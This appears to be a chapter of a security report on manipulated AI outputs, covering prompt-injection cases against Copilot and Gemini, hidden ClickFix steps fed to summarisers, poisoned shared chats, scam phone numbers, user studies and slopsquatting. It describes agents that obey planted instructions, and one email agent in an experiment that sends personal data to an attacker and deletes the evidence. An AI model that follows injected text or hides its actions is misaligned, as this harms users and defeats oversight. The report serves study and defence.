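An employee preparing a wire transfer would see the attacker's account number in a normal answer. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) states that the manipulated answer kept the original file references "for trustworthiness", so it credited the number to the wrong source. The employee would have reason to believe the number because it answered their question, came from a tool their employer had approved, and appeared next to a company file's name. Unlike the Gemini warning, the answer did not require the employee to do anything unusual, because they already intended to pay.

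The demonstration did not involve a real payment, and Zenity reports no success rate. Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* also recounts an earlier attempt in which Copilot ignored the planted instruction and returned the correct bank details from the real spreadsheet. The genuine source had likewise prevailed over the fake DeBank site. In the version that worked on Copilot, the attacker's instruction avoided this by telling the model to disregard everything else.

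Microsoft said that it was investigating and continuously improving its systems. Zenity Labs counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot as of August 2024, none of which stopped the attack. It estimated that if Microsoft blocked the attack's wording, finding a replacement would take minutes on average and a few hours at most. In a later Zenity demonstration, Gemini gave the attacker's bank account to a victim who had asked for a customer's. According to Zenity, as reported by SecurityWeek, the vendors patched the weaknesses this later research found in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio and marked the others "won't fix".

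### Summaries that relay malware commands

In a trick called ClickFix, criminals persuade people to infect their own computers by copying and running a command, which is presented as part of a repair procedure or a check that they are human. In 2025, the security company CloudSEK tested whether an AI summary could deliver such instructions, in a laboratory demonstration with a harmless command.

The researchers controlled a web page that would show a human visitor a few paragraphs about nerve signalling and the immune system. The page's code also contained the ClickFix steps as invisible text, repeated dozens of times so that they made up most of what the model read. CloudSEK calls this repetition "prompt overdose". The code also included an invisible instruction for the model to output only those steps.

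Sider.ai, a commercial summariser, told the user to copy a command, open the Windows "Run" box, paste the command and press Enter. Because these steps were hidden on the page, they would look like the assistant's own advice. But someone who asked for a summary of a biology article would not expect repair instructions, which made the output less convincing. In some runs, the summary gave the steps and then mentioned neuromuscular research. A real attacker would presumably hide the steps in a page about a computer fault, where readers would be looking for a fix.

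CloudSEK says the summary contained only the malicious steps in most cases, but doesn't say how many times it ran the test. It got the same result with a browser extension it had built. It concludes that any summariser that takes in a page's raw code is susceptible, which is a lot to infer from two tools. But in its list of limitations, it acknowledges that other models may behave differently and that software can strip out hidden text first. CloudSEK does not report a response from Sider.ai.

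### Shared conversations that led to malware

Nobody is known to have lost anything to the attacks described so far, but the shared conversations and false support numbers reached real victims. Neither of those two attacks needed a hidden instruction.

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert from a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces the infection to a Google search about clearing disk space. Links to two conversations with AI assistants, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, appeared near the top of the results. Both services let users publish conversations on the provider's own website.

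The attacker was the user in these conversations. They could steer the assistant towards the text they wanted and then publish the result, without injecting anything into anyone else's session. The model was answering its own user, so it was not hijacked in the usual sense. The victim was a stranger who read the conversation later. The instructions looked credible because they appeared on chatgpt.com, the provider's domain. If the attacker had posted them on their own site, a careful reader might have wondered who ran it.

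The victim saw a real conversation, with numbered steps, neatly formatted code and phrases such as "safely removes" and "does not touch your personal data". The instructions were also plausible because people do sometimes clear disk space by typing commands into Terminal, the Mac's command window, and often copy such commands from support forums. Huntress adds that readers tend to take a high position in Google's results as an endorsement.

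The victim ran the command, which downloaded a script that asked for the system password, checked the password in the background, and used it to take full control of the machine. AMOS then collects saved browser passwords, keychain contents and cryptocurrency wallets. If it finds either of two popular wallet applications, it replaces it with a copy that asks for the owner's recovery phrase. The Mac gave no warning because Gatekeeper, the feature that checks downloaded applications, does not inspect commands that a user pastes into Terminal.

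This is much stronger evidence of harm than a laboratory test, although Huntress describes only one infected machine. Its staff found similar poisoned results when they reworded the search in several ways, so the campaign was wider than one case, but they do not estimate the number of victims.

It is also unclear how the links reached the top of the page. Huntress attributes their position to search poisoning, the manipulation of a search engine's rankings, while Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) attributes it to advertisements. But Huntress also says both links appeared above the organic results, which fits advertisements better. The security company Kaspersky found paid advertisements in a related campaign. According to Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025), they led people searching for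 ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to a shared conversation presented as its installation guide. Huntress does not report a response from Google or either AI provider.

### False support numbers in AI search answers

*Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (The Washington Post, August 2025) describes how Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, reached an impostor when he tried to call Royal Caribbean. He needed to book a shuttle to a cruise and couldn't find a customer service number in the company's app, so he searched Google. By his account, the number he called was highlighted in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above some search results.

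The scammers did not control Google or the cruise line. In scams of this type, they post their own phone number on review sites, message boards and other web pages as a company's support line, and repeat it until search systems pick it up. Rivlin saw a direct answer to his question and only had to believe it long enough to call. The impostor who answered did most of the persuading. He knew the price and pickup points of the shuttles in Venice, explained the fees Rivlin questioned, and offered to waive some of them.

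Rivlin agreed to pay $768. He noticed an unfamiliar company name on the charge, and when two more false charges appeared the next day, he cancelled the card and had the charges reversed. "I'm pretty technologically advanced, and I fell for this," he told The Washington Post. The newspaper found that Google and ChatGPT both gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess, which supports his account. A second report, from Android Authority, is weaker because it relies on a Reddit user's claim that an AI Overview gave a scam number to someone trying to correct a name on a Southwest Airlines booking.

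ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (July 2025) reported false phone numbers in PDFs on government and university websites, with matching text on public forums such as Goodreads. One group of scammers had written all of these pages, wording them as questions a customer would ask. To a model, or to a reader who looked at the citations, they would seem to be several respectable, unrelated sources that agreed.

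In December 2025, Aurascape described scammers using the same method, this time also with hacked blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Its researchers asked an assistant, which Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* identifies as Perplexity, for the official Emirates reservations number. The assistant gave them a scam call centre's number and labelled it official. When asked how to book a British Airways flight, it gave the same number and described it as commonly used. The model had only repeated what it found, but labels like these suggest that somebody has verified the number. Aurascape believes this was the first real campaign of its kind, yet ZeroFox had published its findings five months earlier, and Rivlin had already been deceived. Aurascape's researchers asked the questions themselves, so Rivlin's case remains the better evidence that people act on such answers.

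Google told The Washington Post that AI Overviews are effective at directing people to official information for common searches. It said it had acted on several of the false numbers and was working on improvements for rarer searches. OpenAI said many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answers appeared to have been taken down, but its information can take time to update after a page disappears. Until it updates, ChatGPT can keep giving out the scammers' number.

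## Whether people notice a manipulated output

Alex Rivlin became suspicious of the false cruise-line number only after he had paid. One case can't show how often people catch a manipulated answer in time, so researchers have run experiments in which they control an AI system's output and record what users notice, believe or do.

### Why people check an assistant's work too little

Psychologists studied automation bias long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip an independent check when other work already takes up much of their attention.

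*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that can follow. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as the clerk does by paying the wrong account. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, as the clerk would by approving a forged invoice because the assistant didn't object.

People can reasonably rely on an assistant that has been right dozens of times if the only risk is accidental error. That record is weaker evidence against manipulation, because it comes from a period when nobody was manipulating the assistant. An attacker needs only one wrong answer and can choose which answer to corrupt.

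Fluent text makes a manipulated output harder to notice. A colleague who was unsure of an account number would probably sound unsure. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a language model can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it is competent. The clerk can therefore learn very little from its tone.

The clerk has also delegated a task, so they check whether it is finished rather than whether a stranger is telling the truth. A false account number passes this check because it has the right number of digits and appears next to the right supplier's name. To catch it, the clerk would have to open the source or call the supplier, which means redoing some of the delegated work.

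### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues tested how people cope with agent-mediated deception by building HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which people do realistic tasks with an AI agent's help. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and gave each three of nine tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In trial runs, the manipulations worked 98.9 percent of the time, so nearly every participant faced one in every task.

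Some manipulations left visible traces. Hidden text in a job advertisement caused one agent to write the German "Universität" instead of "University" in cover letters. Others were harder to see. An agent that ranked job candidates read invisible praise in one CV, and another agent overstated a patient's score on a depression questionnaire. A travel agent added $10 to one company's fares because a rival's tool description contained an instruction to do so. An email agent sent personal information to an attacker, then deleted both the request and its reply. In one task without an attacker, a secretary agent copied details of a user's heart surgery into a flight booking because it failed to keep two jobs separate.

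Each participant saw one of three warnings: a notice at the start of the experiment, a small icon and reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work until the participant acknowledged it. Participants later said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each agent's output. They reported something in 8.6 percent of cases with the one-time notice, 20.0 percent with the constant reminder and 25.0 percent with the interrupting alert. Every group received a warning, but only 24 percent of the one-time notice group remembered seeing it, so that group was close to unwarned.

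Far fewer participants could say what had happened. They correctly described the attack in 2.7 percent of cases with the one-time notice and 17.2 percent with the interrupting alert. Li and colleagues emphasize the lower figure, but it applies only to the weakest warning.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed the manipulation rose from 6.3 to 40 percent for the cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 percent for a web search with invented citations, but only from 7.9 to 15 percent for the travel fares. Each figure with the alert is probably based on about 20 people. Still, the pattern agrees with earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone.

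Seeing the reminder or the alert also often increased trust in AI systems among participants who still missed the manipulation. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

### What the HAT-Lab percentages count

The 8.6 percent is a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. Of the 69 IT professionals who saw the one-time notice, they report that 6.8 percent noticed something, which would be 4.7 people. Those 69 people did 207 tasks in total, and 14 of 207 is 6.8 percent. Counting tasks instead of people gives whole numbers throughout the results.

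| Warning | IT professionals | Other participants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) | 47 of 549 (8.6%) |
| Constant reminder | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) | 36 of 180 (20.0%) |
| Interrupting alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) | 45 of 180 (25.0%) |

The detection rate is higher when counted by person. The paper lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

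The group sizes are a bigger puzzle. The text reports that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results table gives 183, 60 and 60, and only the table's sizes fit the percentages. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the groups were that uneven, people may not have been assigned to warnings by simple randomization, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

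If the table's numbers are correct, the advantage of the stronger warnings over the one-time notice is too large to attribute to chance. The usual test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error to get a number called z, and chance alone produces a z beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty. Comparing the interrupting alert with the one-time notice gives a z of about 5.8, or about 3.3 if each person's three answers count as only one. But comparing the alert with the constant reminder (45 tasks against 36) gives a z of only 1.1, so the experiment doesn't establish that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

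"Noticing" was also defined broadly enough to include answers of "unsure". Participants then read in the questionnaire for the cover-letter task that a letter had been manipulated, and were asked how serious that was. Anyone who read this before answering about their next task had a reason to report something odd there too.

More seriously, every task contained a manipulation, so there is no way to tell how often participants would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. If they did so in 8 percent of unmanipulated tasks, the 8.6 percent would show almost no ability to detect attacks. Some of the improvement from the alert may also be general suspicion, since people who have just seen a security alert are likely to say something looked questionable.

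Other features of the study could make people look more gullible than they are. Even careful participants had little chance of spotting an email that the agent had already deleted. Li and colleagues also count unnoticed attacks as successful, although their outcome measures don't include whether participants chose the promoted candidate or the wrong ride. Someone could miss the manipulation and still reject the agent's advice for another reason.

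The study therefore gives good evidence that people seldom volunteer that a manipulated output looks wrong, and much weaker evidence about the exact rate.

### Programmers with a poisoned coding assistant

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied what programmers do with bad AI output by giving three short programming tasks to 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool, for comparison. The researchers had trained the model behind both tools on insecure examples, so that certain words in a request triggered an insecure suggestion. Poisoning the training data happens earlier than planting an email or web page, but it looks the same to the user, who sees plausible code from a tool they trust.

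The table shows how many developers in each group wrote code with each flaw. The number in brackets is how many of them did so by accepting the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw in the finished code | No AI tool | Code completion | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| Open to SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
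| Open to injected system commands | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

Nine of the ten developers using the generation tool accepted its vulnerable database code, but nine of the ten in the control group, who had no tool, also wrote vulnerable database code. The poisoned tool had a much more harmful effect on the choice of encryption mode, where most people working alone copied a safe example from the web. Each group had only ten people, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant.

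People with the generation tool typically asked for code, skimmed it, ran it, and submitted it if the output was right. Insecure code can pass that test, just as the false account number passes the clerk's. Most people with the completion tool searched the web first, and the code they pasted in never triggered a suggestion. The completion group may have been safer because their first drafts came from elsewhere, not because they were more careful. One of them had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's insecure one while trying to fix an unrelated error.

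*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar weakness without an attacker. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that produced no error. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some misread evidence of it.

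### Security analysts and falsified verdicts

Security analysts, whose job requires suspicion, now use AI tools too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of people who work in security operations centres, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern. Experiments on these analysts are rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines one with 40 participants but leaves it to future work.

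In the best available experiment, Microsoft tested its own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails, and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy. One group of 56 saw the AI agent's verdict on every email, with a short justification. A control group of 52 worked without the agent.

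The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For example, he changed the verdict on a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 to "not malicious" and attached the agent's justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He wanted to study accidental errors, but a hijacked agent could produce the same kind of output.

Of the analysts who saw the agent's false "not malicious" verdict, 46 percent (about 26 of 56) missed the malicious email, compared with 17 percent (about 9 of 52) of the control group. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = .001). False "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect. Analysts wrongly judged harmless emails malicious 54 percent of the time with the agent and 48 percent without it.

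Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them. The timing supports this, since analysts with the agent spent 53 percent longer on each malicious email than those without it. They investigated when the agent called an email malicious, but a safe verdict let them move on. An attacker trying to get past a trained analyst would therefore do better to make the assistant call something safe than to make it raise a false alarm. The false Gmail alert described earlier was aimed at ordinary users, who can't investigate a warning as an analyst can.

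Unlike HAT-Lab, this experiment also included many correct verdicts, so it shows how trusting the agent helped the analysts. Analysts with the agent correctly cleared 86 percent of the harmless emails, compared with 65 percent in the control group. Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95 percent of the time, which was accurate for the emails they saw. Agreeing with the agent was a sensible policy, so it failed only on the email with the falsified verdict.

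The analysts might have deferred in the same way to a human colleague with that record. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), participants thought security recommendations were equally biased whether they came from a person or an AI, and saw more bias only when they disagreed with the recommendation. The paper calls for further experiments with experienced professionals before anyone applies the result to them.

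### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

Bono's false verdicts came with borrowed justifications, so his experiment can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had 1,192 Americans rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. About half saw only a label, true or false, and the others also saw an explanation generated with GPT-3. Around half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

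Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, so most of the effect came from the label. Explanations that didn't logically support the label were less persuasive for false headlines, so at least some participants were following the reasoning.

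The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), takes its title from a more striking claim, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not pre-registered this comparison, or committed to it before seeing the data. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many participants already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, also lists a paper whose more modest title describes the deceptive systems as "just as convincing" as honest ones.

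*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) supports that weaker version. In the experiment, the attacker could change how the AI explained a wrong answer but not the answer itself. More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in correct answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. Trust depended mainly on the current explanation and carried over little between tasks, although participants who repeatedly caught wrong answers gradually became more wary.

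### Whether experts do better or worse

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which IT professionals notice less than other people because they trust the agent's competence. With the one-time notice, professionals noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks (6.76%) and other participants in 33 of 342 (9.65%), a gap of 2.89 percentage points.

If both groups really notice at the same rate, chance would produce a gap of at least 2.89 points, in either direction, about 24 percent of the time. The best estimate of that shared rate is 47 of 549, or 8.56 percent. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.0856 × 0.9144 × (1/207 + 1/342), which is 0.0246, or 2.46 points, and dividing 2.89 by 2.46 gives a z of about 1.2. Including the participants who saw the other two warnings gives 44 of 357 tasks for professionals and 84 of 552 for everyone else, and z is again about 1.2. The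 calculation treats one person's three tasks as independent, which probably makes the evidence of a difference look slightly stronger than it is.

The paper doesn't test this gap. Its closest comparison is by education. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.64 percent of tasks, and those with less education in 10.68 percent (p = .0028). That difference is statistically significant, but an advanced degree isn't the same as IT expertise. The education figures also imply that participants noticed something in only 75 tasks, while the table above implies 128. The full count can't be 75, because the paper lists 85 people who perceived an attack. Perhaps one analysis left out the "unsure" answers, but this isn't stated in the paper.

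Experts may also have scored lower overall because they did harder tasks, since the medical and programming tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. Li and colleagues do compare professionals with others on the two programming tasks. The rates were 0 percent for professionals and 8.1 percent for others on one task, and 9.1 and 13.5 percent on the other. If there were 37 non-professionals in each comparison, as those percentages suggest, 8.1 and 13.5 percent represent three and five people.

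Results from other experiments differ on who is most at risk. Fan and colleagues found that less educated and younger people were more likely to trust wrong answers, the opposite of HAT-Lab's pattern for education and age. However, Fan and colleagues measured how much people trusted an answer, while HAT-Lab measured whether they thought anything looked odd. In the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues found that people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected, and that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

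Security expertise did not clearly help the programmers either. Oh and colleagues gave a poisoned tool to eight security specialists, and none used a safe encryption key, although most knew about the flaws being tested. One said he was too rushed to think about secure coding. Microsoft analysts with a year's experience or less caught more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests this is because junior staff spend more of their time sorting reported phishing.

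The evidence that expertise helps comes from research on AI advice that was wrong by accident. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The bias was also much weaker in the few of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks. Many HAT-Lab participants likewise lost nothing by choosing the wrong job candidate. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-related pay, and nearly half still accepted a false assurance that an email was safe.

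## Outputs that software runs, displays or installs

The analysts in Bono's experiment could open an email and overrule the agent, but when a model's output goes straight to another program, nobody has the chance to review it first. A browser may display the output, a database may search with it, a shell (the program that carries out typed commands) may run it, or an installer may download the software it names. Text that programs use in these ways is executable output, and an attacker who influences it may not need to convince anyone.

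### How a supplier's email can change a web page

The underlying fault is improper output handling. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes it in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. According to OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the fault resembles "providing users indirect access to additional functionality". Anyone who can influence the model's output can also reach the programs that receive it.

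Suppose the clerk's company has an internal web page on which the assistant lists the day's messages from suppliers. One supplier asks in an email for its name to appear between the HTML tags for bold type. The clerk asks which suppliers wrote today, and the assistant's answer includes `<b>Acme Paper</b>`. The company's software inserts the answer into the page, and the clerk's browser shows the name in bold because it handles these tags the same way as tags written by the company's programmers.

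Bold type is harmless, but software that passes on a bold tag will probably also pass on a script tag, which makes the browser run a program with the clerk's access to the company's site. This attack, called cross-site scripting, is much older than language models.

Filtering the clerk's question wouldn't help, because the question contains nothing malicious. A filter on incoming email could also miss the attack, since the supplier can describe the tags in words and have the model write them. The dangerous characters would then first appear in the model's output.

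MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, cites a real case in which a graphical interface for ChatGPT checked what users typed but not what the model returned, which allowed cross-site scripting. The entry likens many such flaws to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text and later puts it unchecked into a database command. MITRE discourages analysts from classifying real flaws under this entry, partly because the root cause may be an older weakness with its own entry.

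The company could fix its page by encoding the output, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning with harmless equivalents. The right replacement depends on the program that receives the text.

| Receiving program | Example of a risky character | How the program may read it | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | `<` | Start of a tag | Replace it with `&lt;` |
| Database | `'` | End of a piece of quoted text | Use a parameterised query |
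| Shell | `&` | End of one command and start of another | Pass the text separately from the command |
| File system | `/` | Boundary between folder names | Let the program choose the file name |

The company can't delete these characters, because a supplier called O'Brien & Sons has two of them in its name. It also has to encode the model's output separately for each use, rather than once as it leaves the model. If it encoded that name for a browser and then printed the result on an envelope, the envelope would be addressed to "O'Brien &amp;amp; Sons".

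Encoding also can't help when the output is supposed to be a command. Some applications let people question a database in plain English, and the model writes the whole query. A parameterised query protects the data inside a command that a programmer wrote, but here the model writes the command. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the model turns a user's request into a query that deletes every table. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), uses the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for this kind of attack. The main protection is to limit the query's permissions.

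Attackers have already exploited a model that could act on what it read. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account of an attack on Cline, a coding tool. The attacker put an instruction in the title of an issue, a public post in which people report bugs. An AI bot that sorted the issues carried out the instruction, which gave the attacker the token for publishing Cline on npm, the main registry of JavaScript software. For the next eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to their system. There were about 4,000 downloads, but probably fewer affected developers, because automated scanners also download new releases.

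### Images and pages that send data out

Some output can cause harm as soon as an application displays it. To show an image from the web, a browser requests it from the address in the page, and that address can include extra text. MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering* describes an attack in which the model is made to answer with an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains private information from the conversation. The user's application loads the image automatically, and the request delivers the information. The user doesn't have to click anything or believe anything in the answer. In Permiso's Copilot tests, by contrast, data could leave only if the user clicked a link.

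Software makers try to prevent this by restricting which sites a page can contact, but researchers keep finding ways around the restrictions. In June 2026, Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that could steal emails, meeting details and the codes people use to log in. The victim had to click one link. TechRadar lists the three flaws that Taler's company, Varonis, combined:

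- Text in the link became part of Copilot's prompt, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found.
- A race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on timing, affected how Copilot displayed HTML.
- The page's list of permitted sites did not stop the data from leaving, because the attacker could make Microsoft's search engine, Bing, send a request on their behalf.

Only the first flaw depends on how a language model treats its input. The third is a confused deputy problem of the kind Hardy originally described, because the attacker used Bing's permission.

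Microsoft fixed SearchLeak that month. TechRadar gives its severity as 10 out of 10, but The Next Web found a score of 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the US vulnerability database, reflecting the need for a click. The lower score is more credible because the two official records agree. The Next Web also describes two similar earlier attacks on Copilot. Taler reported one against the consumer version in August 2025. Aim Security disclosed the other, EchoLeak, in 2025, and it needed no click.

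OpenAI had a comparable problem with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests and was meant to stop leaks. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains how the security company Check Point got around it. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation, and it isolates the preview so that the page can't reach the user's data or contact other sites freely. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window from the preview, but a second page nested inside the first could open a pop-up that escaped the restrictions. An attacker could use the pop-up to send out chat messages or to show a fake ChatGPT update containing malware. In the desktop application, stealing the messages required no action from the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

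Another company, Parameter Labs, found a different flaw in the same preview feature. An attacker could publish a conversation containing a malicious page and send someone the link. If the recipient opened the preview, the attacker's code ran with the recipient's logged-in access to ChatGPT. The Mac users Huntress studied had to copy a command from a shared conversation, but here opening the preview was enough. Both ChatGPT flaws were in the preview feature rather than the model, so even a better model would have needed a safe way to display the pages it wrote.

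### Package names that models invent

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from public registries. The largest registries for Python and JavaScript are PyPI and npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and they make this mistake predictably enough for attackers to exploit. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone asks models for code, collects the invented package names, and publishes a package containing malware under one of them. The next programmer or agent to follow the same recommendation installs it. The model isn't hijacked, because the attacker never puts any text into it.

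The standard measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models that are now long out of date. The models generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from popular programming questions and from tasks based on the descriptions of real packages. Of the 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7 percent named packages that didn't exist, using 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2 percent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the 13 open ones.

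Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent. An attacker wants a name that comes back every time, because more people will receive it.

These rates don't measure how often people would have installed a package. Only 7 percent of outputs contained an install command. The researchers collected other names by asking each model which packages its code or the task required, as a programmer might after seeing an error message.

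Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, also had a rate of 3.6 percent, so the leading models had hardly improved. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8 percent, was now level with the commercial models. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and did not question the models afterwards. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, making their rates look too low.

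Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models. One small Qwen model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named.

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who managed to register one of these names could reach customers of several AI companies with a single package. Few people seem to be trying this so far. Of 2,282 names that were unregistered when a model produced them, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names away from criminals. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that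 had hosted malware before the registries took it down.

### Whether anyone installs them

An invented package name does harm only if somebody installs the package. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift, a name that a model had apparently made by blending the names of two real packages. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he traced the name to a set of AI-written instruction files for coding agents, which programmers had copied into 237 repositories without checking. His empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for scanners and other automated systems. It then had one to four a day, while an unused package would have none. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions, which is likely, but download counts don't show who made the requests.

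*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test by researchers at an Israeli startup, who scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and large companies. They looked for llms.txt files, which site owners write for AI agents to read. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. Agents including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved, according to records of the installs. Models had not necessarily invented the names, as some may have been typing errors or packages that had since changed their names, according to TechRadar's *Top AI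 tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

Code repositories carry a similar risk. A user may ask an agent to download a GitHub project by name alone, so the agent has to supply the owner's account name. For recent projects, models often guess wrong, and an attacker can register the wrong guess. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested this on five coding products by planting a repository that contained instructions for the agents. In 20 attempts with each setup, the agents downloaded the planted repository between 7 and 20 times and carried out the instructions between 4 and 13 times. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which the researchers asked to install add-on "skills", followed planted instructions in 4 to 10 of ten attempts. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose names that models tend to get wrong,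 as a real attacker would.

Confirmed slopsquatting attacks are much harder to find. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, where an agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already filled with malware. The engineer looked it up, saw that its repository was only days old, and stopped. The account is second-hand and does not name the package. The headline figure of 19.7 percent comes from the old models that Spracklen and colleagues tested, and is about four times the rate that Churilov measured. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* cites unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name resembles that of a real one. The malware is real, but a person could confuse the two names without a model's involvement. None of these cases involves an infection traced to a name that a model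 invented.

### Whether an attacker can socially engineer a program

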